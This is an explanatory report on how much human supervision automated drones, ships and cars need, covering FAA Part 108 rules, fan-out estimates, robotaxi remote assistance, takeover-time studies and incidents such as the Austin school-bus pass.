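The proposal relies on software to keep drones away from other aircraft. Before a flight, the company describes which block of airspace it will use and when. An automated data service, which may belong to the company or a contractor, compares this plan with those of other drone operators so that the operators can resolve any overlap. During the flight, software checks that the drone keeps to its plan. If an aircraft that broadcasts its position comes too close, the drone detects the signal and moves out of the way.

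The coordinator is on the loop for most of this and probably out of the loop for last-moment avoidance. Taking these jobs away from the coordinator lets one person supervise many drones. It also makes an aircraft that the drone cannot detect a serious problem, because a coordinator with 20 drones can't be expected to spot it on a camera picture.

#### The dispute over who gives way

Many aircraft carry ADS-B Out, a transmitter that broadcasts their position, but some crop-dusters, helicopters and older light aircraft do not. Drones now have to give way to all of them. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a notice asking for further comments on the proposal, describes a large change. A Part 108 drone would have priority over an aircraft with people aboard unless that aircraft was:

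- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative;
- flying in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds busier airports;
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport; or
- flying over an area in the highest of five population-density categories.

The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-dusting pilots, argued in *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) that many of the proposed rule's provisions severely endanger crewed aircraft at low altitude. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, complained that the FAA had shifted the burden of avoiding collisions onto crewed aircraft. Furchtgott-Roth, by contrast, argued in a comment published by the Heritage Foundation that the proposal has strong safety margins and would pose as little risk to crewed flights as reasonably possible.

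The pilots have the better argument about the duty to yield, because they can give way only to what they can see. A crop-duster pilot who spots a small drone 500 metres ahead, closing at 80 metres per second, has about six seconds to recognise it and turn while also watching for power lines, and many pilots would not see the drone at that distance.

Sensors that detect aircraft not broadcasting their position add weight and cost to drones, and some commenters told the FAA that the technology was too expensive and its value unproven. Companies that already fly drones told Aerospace America that they did not know what equipment would satisfy the new rules on staying clear of other aircraft.

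Many commenters would rather have every low-flying aircraft broadcast its position. The FAA considered requiring ADS-B Out below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost. When it reopened comments for 14 days in January 2026, it asked about cheaper devices and whether these could alert a pilot when they failed. A pilot unaware of a failed transmitter would believe they had priority over a drone, while the drone would act as if it had priority.

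FAA counted roughly 3,100 comments on its original proposal, and more than half discussed right of way. It published the proposal on 7 August 2025, and Congress had given it 16 months from then to issue a final rule. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline. The right-of-way and staffing provisions could therefore still change.

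### How many drones per person

The proposed Part 108 sets no general numerical limit on how many aircraft one person may supervise. Nilsson summarises the relevant provision as a ban on assigning a coordinator more drones than they can safely handle, in emergencies as well as normal conditions. The manufacturer would have to publish a ratio of aircraft to coordinators in its operating instructions. The FAA would consider proposals to fly several drones case by case.

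Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* interprets the draft as allowing one person to supervise a fleet in some operations but only one drone in others. This is compatible with Nilsson's account if the limit starts at one drone per person and a company has to qualify for a higher one.

The proposal's fleet caps limit how many active aircraft a company can have, not how many each coordinator can supervise. A company with a permit, the simpler kind of approval, could have up to 100 active aircraft for parcel delivery, 25 for surveying and 10 for farming. It could divide the 100 delivery drones among five coordinators or 50. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which often has no fleet cap but requires a formal safety management system.

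Leaving the ratio of drones to supervisors open is defensible, because a drone that can land itself safely almost anywhere needs less attention than one that can't. But manufacturers can sell more drones by advertising a high ratio, and delivery companies will save on wages. The rule will only work if the FAA asks for good evidence to support the ratio.

Some companies already have permission for one pilot to supervise many drones. Press reports have put Wing's limit in the United States at 32 drones per pilot. Percepto, which makes drones for inspecting industrial sites, has announced an FAA waiver for 30. These figures are maximums, so they don't show how many drones a pilot usually has in the air or how often one needs help.

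Wisk's published concept for its four-passenger air taxi has a much lower ratio of aircraft to supervisors, with one "multi-vehicle supervisor" on the ground for up to three aircraft. Each aircraft flies a planned route, steers itself and handles most faults. The supervisor follows each flight, deals with air traffic control, and can intervene, for instance by sending an aircraft to a different landing site.

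The gap between three and 32 is justified. If a delivery drone comes down in a field, the damage may be limited to the drone and its cargo, but an air taxi has to bring its passengers to a suitable landing site. Air taxis will also share airspace with airliners. If their supervisors talk to air traffic controllers by voice, that alone limits how many aircraft each can oversee, because one person can't hold two radio conversations at once.

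### The fan-out estimate

Robotics researchers at Brigham Young University developed the usual way of estimating how many vehicles one person can manage, which they called **fan-out**. It depends on two quantities. **Neglect time** is how long a vehicle can do without attention before its performance becomes unacceptable. **Interaction time** is how long the person needs to put it right. The estimate is:

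**vehicles per person = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Suppose a drone can fly by itself for nine minutes and then needs one minute of an operator's attention. During those nine minutes, the operator can help nine other drones for one minute each, so one operator can supervise ten drones in total.

This estimate assumes that the operator notices and understands each problem immediately. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting. It may wait because the operator is busy with another vehicle, is working out what this one is doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs attention. If waiting adds two minutes to each one-minute interaction, the estimate becomes 9 ÷ 3 + 1, or 4 vehicles.

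So two minutes of confusion cut the number of aircraft one operator can supervise from 10 to four. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, including waiting time reduced the predicted number by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. Even in a highly automated design, where the aircraft asked for help only in exceptional cases, waiting caused by this loss of awareness reduced the number by 36%. Better autopilots alone will not recover all of that capacity, so the display also has to show quickly which aircraft needs help and why.

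Even four is a maximum, since it keeps the operator busy all the time. With the original numbers, each drone takes one minute in every 10, so 10 drones would take up all of the operator's time and leave none for breaks or unexpected events. If the operator should be busy no more than 70% of the time, the limit is seven drones.

Neglect time also changes during a journey. A ship might need ten minutes of attention after each hour on its own in open ocean, which gives a fan-out of seven, but constant attention in a harbour entrance, which gives a fan-out of one. MUNIN, a European research project that ended in 2015, planned for one operator ashore to monitor six cargo ships. That is plausible if the ships are far from land, but much less so if two of them reach port at the same time. The MASS Code requires a remote centre to be certified for each ship separately, so the authorities can ask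 how it would handle simultaneous arrivals.

### What the experiments found

In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) had 36 licensed pilots fly simulated military missions with one drone and with two. The pilots had to navigate, search for targets and watch for system faults. Some had an autopilot, some had sounds to alert them to faults, and some had neither. Both aids reduced the interference between tasks. The autopilot improved navigation, and it also improved the search for targets, presumably because it freed the pilots to look at the camera picture. This supports the claim that automation lets one person do more, but the study tested at most two drones, far fewer than 32.

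In a larger test, described in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) asked 42 US Navy personnel to supervise 8, 12 or 16 missiles that flew themselves, and to redirect them in flight as new targets appeared. The operators' performance and awareness of the situation were significantly worse with 16 missiles. The results also suggested that performance drops once people are busy more than about 70% of the time, and the figure of seven drones above is based on that threshold.

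*Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies one team's swarm commander during US military field exercises with ground and air robots. The commander completed the missions, although estimates of the commander's workload often crossed the threshold for overload. The commander gave orders to groups of robots and did not need to know what each one was doing.

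The swarm result offers limited support to delivery companies and almost none to Wisk. A military swarm can still succeed after losing several robots, but an air-taxi company can't accept losing one aircraft in 20. The commander was also highly trained and busy throughout, whereas a delivery coordinator may go hours with nothing happening. None of these experiments tested whether someone could supervise a fleet through a dull 14-hour day and then respond well to a rare emergency.

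### When every vehicle calls at once

Companies can answer that their drones need help so rarely that two will seldom need it at once. The arithmetic supports this if the problems are independent. If each of 10 drones needs attention 2% of the time, the chance that none needs it at a given moment is 0.98 to the 10th power, or about 81.7%. The chance that exactly one does is about 16.7%. Two or more need attention at once the remaining 1.6% of the time, or about one minute per hour.

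| Drones per person | Two or more need help at once | Time per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 4 seconds |
| 10 | 1.6% | 1 minute |
| 30 | 12% | 7 minutes |

Overlapping calls increase faster than the fleet does, and tripling the fleet from 10 to 30 drones makes them about seven times as common. A company can still manage them by having a colleague take some calls or having each drone hover until its turn.

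The calculation fails when the problems have the same cause. If the 10 drones failed independently, all of them would need help at the same moment about once in 100 million billion tries. But a thunderstorm that crosses the delivery area once a year can make that happen once a year. Satellite navigation jamming, a mobile-network failure or a faulty software update can also affect all 10 at once. Part 108 would add another possible shared cause, because several companies may use the same automated data service. An outage could affect all their drones at once, and a colleague in the next seat may then be just as busy.

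If ten drones need help at once and each takes one minute of the operator's time, the tenth waits nine minutes. With 30 drones, the last one waits 29 minutes, which may be longer than its battery lasts. An average taken over a calm month would not show this, so a company that wants one operator to supervise 30 drones should have to show what happens when all 30 have the same problem at once.

The best solution is for the drones to need no individual help in such an event. Each can carry instructions for what to do if it loses the link or its satellite position, as larger remotely piloted aircraft already do. For a storm, the coordinator can send a single command that brings the whole fleet home. Every drone then needs enough battery to wait for a landing pad. If 10 drones return together to two pads and each occupies a pad for a minute, the last pair will circle for four minutes.

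Regulators will also need better data to judge these plans. Part 108 would make operators report data including flight hours, unplanned landings, lost communications and failures of a data service. However, the FAA's summary of the reporting duties does not include successful interventions, so the reports might not show how often drones needed a person or how long they waited for one. Both numbers go into the fan-out estimate, and for now only the companies have them.

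## How road vehicles divide control, and why

Driverless taxi companies also have a few people helping a large fleet, but most cars with automated steering still have a driver in the seat. Road vehicles use three arrangements: driver assistance (SAE level 2), conditional automation (level 3), and driverless taxis that remote staff advise (level 4).

### Driver assistance and the camera in the dashboard

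Tesla, General Motors, Ford and many other carmakers sell systems that keep a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead. The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes international vehicle rules. Under its regulation on these systems, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must monitor at all times.

Makers have mostly practical reasons for relying on the driver. The driver is in the car anyway and can deal with whatever the software can't, so the system can be useful before it is good enough to drive alone. It needs fewer sensors and no backup steering, which keeps it cheap enough for ordinary cars. Makers also argue that it makes long drives less tiring. The driver usually stays legally responsible, which benefits the maker.

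Bainbridge's objection to making people monitor machines applies fully here, and drivers have no training in it. Carmakers have responded by monitoring the driver.

Older cars checked the driver's attention by measuring the force of the hands on the steering wheel. A driver could pass this check with one hand on the wheel while reading a phone, and some people hung weights from the wheel. Newer cars have a small camera facing the driver, usually with an infrared lamp for use in the dark. Software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing and whether the eyelids are closing. If the driver looks away for too long, the car shows a warning, then adds a sound or vibration, and may finally slow down and lock the driving system off for the rest of the trip.

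In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded that Tesla's Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. A few months later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American insurers fund, tested the safeguards on 14 driver-assistance systems and rated 11 poor and only one acceptable. The institute rated the design of the safeguards and did not measure crashes, so its results show that carmakers could do better, but not how many crashes better monitoring would prevent.

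Even a good camera has limits as a way to monitor drivers. The European Union requires new cars to warn a driver who looks away for about 3.5 seconds at higher speeds, and a car at 130 km/h travels 126 metres in that time. A camera also can't detect whether a driver who is facing the road is thinking about it.

### Conditional automation and the ten-second wait

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the rules for cars whose drivers may stop watching the road. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic, which in practice means motorways. The first version limited the system to 60 km/h, so it was useful mainly in traffic jams. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, amendments adopted in June 2022 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes.

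The driver may look away but not fall asleep or climb into the back. The car has to keep finding signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate movement or use of the controls. When it needs the driver, the sequence is as follows:

1. The car issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. It does this when it is about to leave its design domain, for example because the motorway is ending, or when it detects a fault. UNECE also requires the car to suspend whatever the driver was watching on its built-in screens.
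2. The car keeps driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning has to become more insistent within four seconds.
3. If the driver takes the controls, the system switches off.
4. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a **minimal-risk manoeuvre**, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request began. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. That is firm but well short of an emergency stop.

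After a severe failure, the car can skip the wait and start the manoeuvre at once.

A car at 130 km/h covers 361 metres during the ten-second wait. Braking takes another nine seconds and 163 metres, so the car has to drive safely without human help for about 19 seconds and more than 500 metres. At the original limit of 60 km/h, it would have to do so for only 14 seconds and about 200 metres.

The car therefore has to respond by itself when a lorry ahead brakes suddenly, while the driver is the backup for slower problems such as roadworks or heavy rain. The makers' case for conditional automation depends on this division, which frees drivers' time on the easiest roads without requiring a car that can finish every journey. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have sold such systems, but only on expensive models.

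The driver has ten seconds to take over, twice as long as a pilot has to start following a TCAS instruction. But the pilot is already watching the instruments, while the driver may have been reading. Experiments with drivers offer some evidence on whether ten seconds is enough. If the driver doesn't take over in time, the car stops on the motorway, possibly in a live lane, which is dangerous.

### Taking the driver out

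Google tried relying on a person in the driver's seat before it turned to driverless taxis. In 2013, it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on motorways and told them to keep watching the road. Cameras in the cars recorded them using phones, putting on make-up and, in one case, sleeping. Google dropped the product and concentrated on cars that never need the passenger to take over. Waymo, the Alphabet company that grew out of this project, still reasons that a car shouldn't need people to take over if they can't be relied on to do so.

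Driverless cars still need people, though in a different role. In *Automated vehicle safety reforms*, Australia's National Transport Commission describes **remote assistance** as help from a distant person when the automated system meets a situation it can't manage, while the system still does all the driving. The helper might draw a path around an obstacle or confirm one the car suggested.

The companies gave the fullest account of this work in early 2026, when Aurora (2026), a self-driving truck company, and six other firms answered questions from Edward Markey, a US senator. Motional's letter describes a typical exchange. Suppose one of its taxis reaches a hotel entrance where temporary barriers block the usual lane:

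1. The taxi recognises that the layout is unusual, stops safely and sends a request, with camera views and a proposed plan.
2. A remote agent looks at the scene and approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to reach a clear outer lane.
3. The taxi checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect at that moment. If a cyclist is now in the way, it waits.
4. When the path is clear, the taxi steers and brakes itself along it.
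5. If remote advice can't solve the problem, the taxi stays where it is and Motional sends someone.

In 2022, about 90% of remote interactions with Motional's taxis were about getting around unusual stationary obstacles. That share has since fallen to about 6%. The taxis have presumably improved at passing obstacles, but the smaller share does not show that the total number of remote interactions has fallen.

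### Waymo's remote staff

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer disclosed that some of the company's remote assistants work in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Two weeks later, Waymo published figures in *Advice, not control* (2026) and in its letter to Markey.

| Waymo, February 2026 | |
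|---|---|
| Vehicles | Over 3,000, in six US cities |
| Paid trips | Over 400,000 a week |
| Distance | Over 4 million miles a week |
| Remote agents on duty at any time | About 70, roughly half of them in the Philippines |
| Centres | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines |
| Typical one-way signal delay | 0.15 seconds from US centres, 0.25 seconds from abroad |

That is about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The ratio is similar to those of the drone companies, but Waymo's agents answer requests rather than watch a set of cars. Each agent takes the next request from a shared queue, usually answers it within seconds, and returns to the pool. Waymo also says in its letter that only a US team of senior agents handles collisions and deals with the police.

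These figures don't make clear how much the cars depend on people. Together the cars drive four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles every hour. If each request took 30 seconds and agents were busy 70% of the time, 70 agents could answer about 5,900 requests an hour, or one for every four miles driven. The true rate could be far lower. In 2023 the chief executive of Cruise, then Waymo's main rival, said remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4% of the time.

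In *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticizes all seven companies for refusing to disclose how often their staff intervene. Waymo replied that the number of requests means little, because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a fair point about requests, but the senator also asked how often human input changed a car's plan, which would be a much better measure of the cars' dependence on people. Waymo withheld that number as a trade secret.

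Philip Koopman, an engineer who often criticises the industry, maintains that all robotaxis have remote drivers, though "driver" overstates the role of someone who can't steer or brake. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that what matters is whether the car and its remote assistant are safe enough together. This is the right test, and Waymo's crash record is relevant evidence because it covers cars and assistants together. Waymo reports that over their first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers had in the same areas. The comparison is Waymo's own, and it leaves out dangerous mistakes that didn't cause a crash.

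### When the advice is wrong

One such mistake happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, an empty Waymo approached a school bus from the opposite direction at about 7:55 a.m. Children were boarding, and the bus had its red lights flashing and stop arms out, so Texas law required traffic to stop.

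The Waymo was the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent its remote staff the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car went past, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

Waymo's cars had already passed stopped school buses illegally without human input. In December 2025, the company recalled its vehicles to update their software after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In January, the car initially responded correctly, but a person's input then led it to pass the bus.

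All seven companies had told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this, and it does, though more for advice about what the car is seeing than for advice about where to drive. If an agent suggests a path and a cyclist is on it, the car can detect the cyclist and refuse. In Austin, the car requested help because it couldn't confidently identify what was in front of it, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. In a safer design, a "yes" would be enough to keep the car waiting, but a "no" would need a second agent to confirm it whenever the cameras picked up anything like flashing red lights. This would delay some passengers by a few seconds.

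Markey's office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain this case. The investigators haven't yet determined why the agent gave that answer.

### Why few companies steer from a distance

Remote staff could avoid some misunderstandings by driving the car themselves. Most companies don't allow this, and Waymo's letter gives delay as the reason. As with remotely piloted aircraft, signals are delayed in both directions. Motional told Markey's office that they take about 0.3 seconds from car to agent and 0.08 seconds back. In those 0.38 seconds, a car moves five metres at 30 mph and 11 metres at 65 mph, and the person's reaction time adds to that distance. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. Advice about a stopped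 car can arrive a second late without harm if the car rechecks the advice before moving.

Losing the connection is worse than delay, because it leaves a remotely driven car without a driver, while a car that drives itself can still pull over. Security is another reason to keep the driving on board. Aurora designs its trucks to accept no steering, braking or accelerator commands from outside, so an intruder can't use such commands to control them. A remote driver can also steer only one car at a time, so a taxi company would save little by moving its drivers to an office.

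Tesla is the exception among the seven, because it says in its letter that its staff may take direct control as a last resort, starting at no more than 2 mph and never exceeding 10 mph. This lets them move a car that is blocking traffic without waiting for someone to arrive. The speed limit makes sense, because with Motional's delay a car at 10 mph would move only 1.7 metres before a command took effect. Waymo has a more limited tool, which prompts a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo says nobody has used it outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

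Germany has rules for both remote advice and remote steering. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, who can switch a vehicle off or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but doesn't drive it. A separate ordinance, in effect since 1 December 2025, allows remote driving on public roads for a five-year trial. The remote driver steers the car from a control station, within an area that the authorities have approved.

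Remote driving suits a different business from Waymo's. The German company Vay, which already operates in Las Vegas, rents out cars that a remote driver delivers to the customer and collects afterwards. Vay needs no expensive self-driving software, and because customers do most of the driving, its staff are free to move other cars.

### When pulling over does harm

Almost every arrangement for dividing control of a car relies on the car being able to stop or pull over when something goes wrong. An accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 showed the risk of this. A human driver hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran into her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, as Cruise had programmed it to do after such a crash. The taxi dragged the woman about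 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after certain crashes. General Motors, which owned the company, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Pulling over is normally sensible, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another accident. But the car has to keep moving to do it, which is safe only if it can detect what is around it. After a collision, the person most at risk may be under the car, where its sensors work poorly. A human driver would have known that they had hit someone and would probably have got out to look.

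The right fallback depends on what went wrong. A car that has lost its data link can still sense its surroundings and should usually get out of the way, but one that may have hit a person should stay still until someone has checked. On 23 January 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a Waymo braked but struck a child who had run out between stopped cars. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. Yet Waymo wrote in its letter that its cars are meant to pull over after detecting a collision, whether or not a person has confirmed it. That rule is dangerous unless the car can reliably recognise when it shouldn't move.

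### The UN's global rules

In June 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules approved the first global regulations for cars that drive themselves without supervision. It adopted identical requirements under two treaties, from 1958 and 1998, as CTV News reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026). Countries in the 1958 treaty, including EU members, Japan and Britain, recognise each other's approvals, so a maker can get a car approved in one and sell it in the others. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, which does not provide for mutual recognition.

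The 1958 version is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object. The rules will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

A maker must show that its automated driving system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN rules require a documented argument with evidence, which the authorities review, and continued monitoring once the cars are on the road. They don't rely on a fixed list of driving tests.

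The rules are much less clear about remote staff. According to a proposal for the next version, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one of them, switching the system off remotely. Draft guidance, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would explain that the car continues to do all the driving while it gets remote support, so remote steering would not count as support. The guidance would still not specify how good the advice from remote staff has to be, and the quality of that advice was the problem in Austin.

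### Why the three sectors differ

Much of the difference between aircraft, ships and cars comes from their operating conditions. This table gives approximate figures for ordinary airliners, merchant ships and cars.

| | Airliners | Merchant ships | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time to a collision** | Minutes for a controller; 15 to 35 seconds when TCAS calls for a manoeuvre | 10 to 30 minutes in open water; under a minute in a harbour | One to a few seconds |
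| **Stopping** | Impossible in flight | Usually possible, but a large ship may need a mile or more | Possible in seconds; risky in a fast lane |
| **Operator training** | Hundreds of flying hours or more, then regular simulator checks | A year or more at sea, then periodic renewal | One driving test; weeks of training for remote assistants |
| **Who coordinates traffic** | Air traffic controllers | The ships' officers, under the collision rules; shore services in busy ports | Nobody, beyond signals and road rules |
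| **Data link** | Protected radio frequencies; satellite delay beyond the horizon | Mobile networks near shore, satellites offshore | Public mobile networks, with gaps |
| **Vehicles worldwide** | About 30,000 | About 100,000 | Over a billion |
| **Cost of redundancy** | Small beside the price of the aircraft | Moderate | Large beside the price of the car |

Road vehicles divide control differently from aircraft and ships mainly because of how quickly they must react and whether they can stop. A car has to avoid collisions itself because it can't wait for a remote operator to notice a pedestrian, but it can often stop and get human help with less urgent problems. An airliner can't stop in flight, which favours backup systems and a second pilot. A ship in open water usually has time to call someone to the bridge or alert a centre ashore.

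Training affects what a designer can reasonably hand back to the operator. Airline pilots practise failures in a simulator, so an autopilot can disconnect and leave them to fly. A ship's officer has the skill but may need time to work out the situation, which favours an early alarm. A driver who passed one test 30 years ago needs either a long warning or a car that doesn't need the driver to take over. Remote assistants are trained for a narrow job (Motional's training takes about 60 days), so it makes sense to ask them narrow questions.

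A fixed lost-link procedure works well in the air because of air traffic control. At sea, officers have to judge what the other ship intends, and a system that explains its proposed turn is more useful to them than one that only announces it. On the road, remote advice is most useful when a scene is hard for software to interpret, such as a police officer waving a car through a red light. Poor mobile coverage is another reason to use remote advice rather than remote steering, since a car can wait for an answer but not for a steering command.

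Cost is the main reason that redundancy and the number of vehicles affect how control is divided. Suppose a spare set of computers, brakes and steering motors costs $20,000. It would add 0.02% to the price of a $100 million airliner, but 50% to the price of a $40,000 car. The owner of a taxi that earns fares all day might recover that cost, but the owner of a private car that sits parked most of the time probably wouldn't. There are also too many cars to pay a professional to supervise each one, so the choice is between an ordinary driver and a small staff whose help the cars rarely need.

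These explanations work less well at the edges of each sector. A delivery drone is an aircraft, but it flies slowly, can hover or land in a field, and costs little. Both its conditions and its supervision are closer to a driverless taxi's than to an airliner's. Busy harbours are harder to explain. A ship there has little time to react and can't stop quickly, which ought to favour automation, yet ports add people. A local pilot comes aboard, tugs stand by and a shore service directs traffic. Local knowledge and long-standing law seem to matter more there than reaction time.

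On motorways, where there are no pedestrians or oncoming traffic, a car can often give its driver ten seconds' notice to take over, much as an autopilot can in cruise. But stopping, the car's great advantage in town, is most dangerous on motorways.

Driver assistance requires an ordinary driver to monitor the machine constantly. Of all the arrangements, it is the least suited to its operating conditions, because drivers have less time to react and less training than the people who oversee aircraft and ships. It is still the most common arrangement on the road, because the carmaker doesn't have to pay the driver and the driver usually takes the blame.

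## Whether a supervisor can take over in time

Any arrangement that keeps a person as the backup works only if that person has enough time. The condition is an inequality:

**time available > time to notice + understand + decide + act + the vehicle's response time**

The time available is how long the vehicle has before it hits something if nothing changes. The vehicle's response time is the part of that time it needs to brake, climb or turn. Remote supervision adds the delay on the data link, and supervising a fleet adds the wait while the supervisor deals with another vehicle.

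Positions on human oversight rest on different guesses about how much time a supervisor needs to take over and how much is available. Pilots' associations expect two people to notice and understand a problem sooner than one, while advocates of remote command at sea rely on ships having minutes to spare. The MASS Code's term "ample time" also means that the time available must exceed the time needed, but it doesn't put a figure on either.

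### Three seconds, thirty seconds and twelve minutes

A car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) will reach a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead in 3.3 seconds. Braking hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 56 metres to stop. That leaves 44 metres, or just under 1.5 seconds, for the driver to notice the obstacle, recognise it and press the pedal. Swerving allows about 1.6 seconds, because moving three metres sideways with a firm turn of the wheel takes about 1.7.

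An attentive driver can just about manage this, but not one who spends those 1.5 seconds looking at a phone or who first has to work out that the car's software has missed the obstacle.

In the air, TCAS issues its instruction to climb or descend about 15 seconds before the predicted closest approach at low altitude, and about 35 seconds before it at high cruising altitude. It assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and then accelerates gently, at a quarter of a g, into a climb or descent of 1,500 feet per minute. An aircraft that starts level can then move about 710 feet vertically with 35 seconds' notice, but only about 210 feet with 15 seconds' notice. If the pilot takes ten seconds to respond instead of five, the distance in the 15-second case falls to about 85 feet.

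TCAS aims for a vertical gap of roughly 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude. If two aircraft start at the same height with 15 seconds to go, neither can create that gap alone at the standard rate of climb or descent, so both crews need to respond. Five seconds is a realistic allowance for the pilots to respond because TCAS has already detected and assessed the threat and selected the manoeuvre. It also announces the traffic 10 to 15 seconds before the instruction, so the pilots are usually looking at the display when the instruction comes. The Tupolev crew at Überlingen had 36 seconds but lost that time because the controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions.

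Two ships six nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 15 knots each, would meet in 12 minutes, but an officer has to start turning well before then to avoid the other ship. To pass one nautical mile clear of a ship that holds its course, an officer who turns 30 degrees has to begin when the ships are still 3.9 miles apart, a little over four minutes after the start. An officer who turns 60 degrees can wait until they are two miles apart, eight minutes after the start. These figures assume that the ship changes course instantly, but IMO's manoeuvring standards allow a 300-metre ship to travel up to 1,350 metres ahead before it has turned through 90 degrees, which takes about three minutes at 15 knots.

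Late detection can use up the rest of the time a supervisor has to take over. If a radar or camera first picks up a small boat at two miles, and the closing speed is still 30 knots, only four minutes remain. A supervisor may spend three of those minutes dealing with another ship, and one who isn't watching can miss the chance to take over, however much time there is.

### Hands on the wheel, and a picture of the traffic

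Researchers have measured takeovers most often in driving simulators. In a typical experiment, the car drives itself while the driver reads or plays a game, then sounds an alert, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to steer or brake. The mean time was just under three seconds in a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 such studies. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a device or looking away from the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

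Even if drivers take three seconds on average, a few may be dangerously slow, and the backup has to work for them too. In a University of Southampton study, 26 people drove on a simulated motorway and received takeover requests that were not urgent. The median response time was about four and a half seconds, or about six when they had been reading, but individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. The headline of Popular Science's article on the study, *People are bad at taking over from autonomous cars*, is more negative than the results support, because the drivers had no deadline and some may have taken their time. Still, the slowest took more than twice the ten seconds that UN rules give the driver of a level 3 car before the car may start to stop.

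These times also measure only how quickly people regain the controls, and understanding the situation again takes longer. At Delft University of Technology, 34 people watched animated motorway scenes lasting 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstructed the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars. They placed the cars more accurately the longer they watched, up to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their speed estimates were still improving at 20 seconds. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, drivers' steering took about 35 to 40 seconds to settle after they took over.

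Longer notice seems to help with at least some of this. In another simulator experiment, 16 drivers received either five or 50 seconds' notice before a traffic-jam system handed back control. With 50 seconds, they seemed to control speed and distance better in the minute after the handover. The sample was small and the situation was deliberately easy, so the experiment doesn't show how much notice a driver would need in heavy traffic.

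Together, the experiments suggest that ten seconds is usually enough for a driver to take the wheel but often too little to understand fast traffic. Under UN rules, the car deals with sudden hazards only until the driver takes the controls, so a driver who takes over after two seconds loses the car's help when they understand the traffic least. A safer design might keep emergency braking and lane support active for about half a minute after the driver takes over.

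### Four minutes over the Atlantic

The crew of Air France flight 447 took over the controls almost at once but never worked out what the aircraft was doing. The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. A few hours later, it was cruising at 35,000 feet in the dark, near storms. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit.

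At 2:10 a.m. UTC, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. Because the readings disagreed, the autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust control, and the flight computers switched to alternate law, which has no stall protection. About a second later, the pilot flying announced that he had the controls, which was an excellent takeover if judged only by how quickly he responded.

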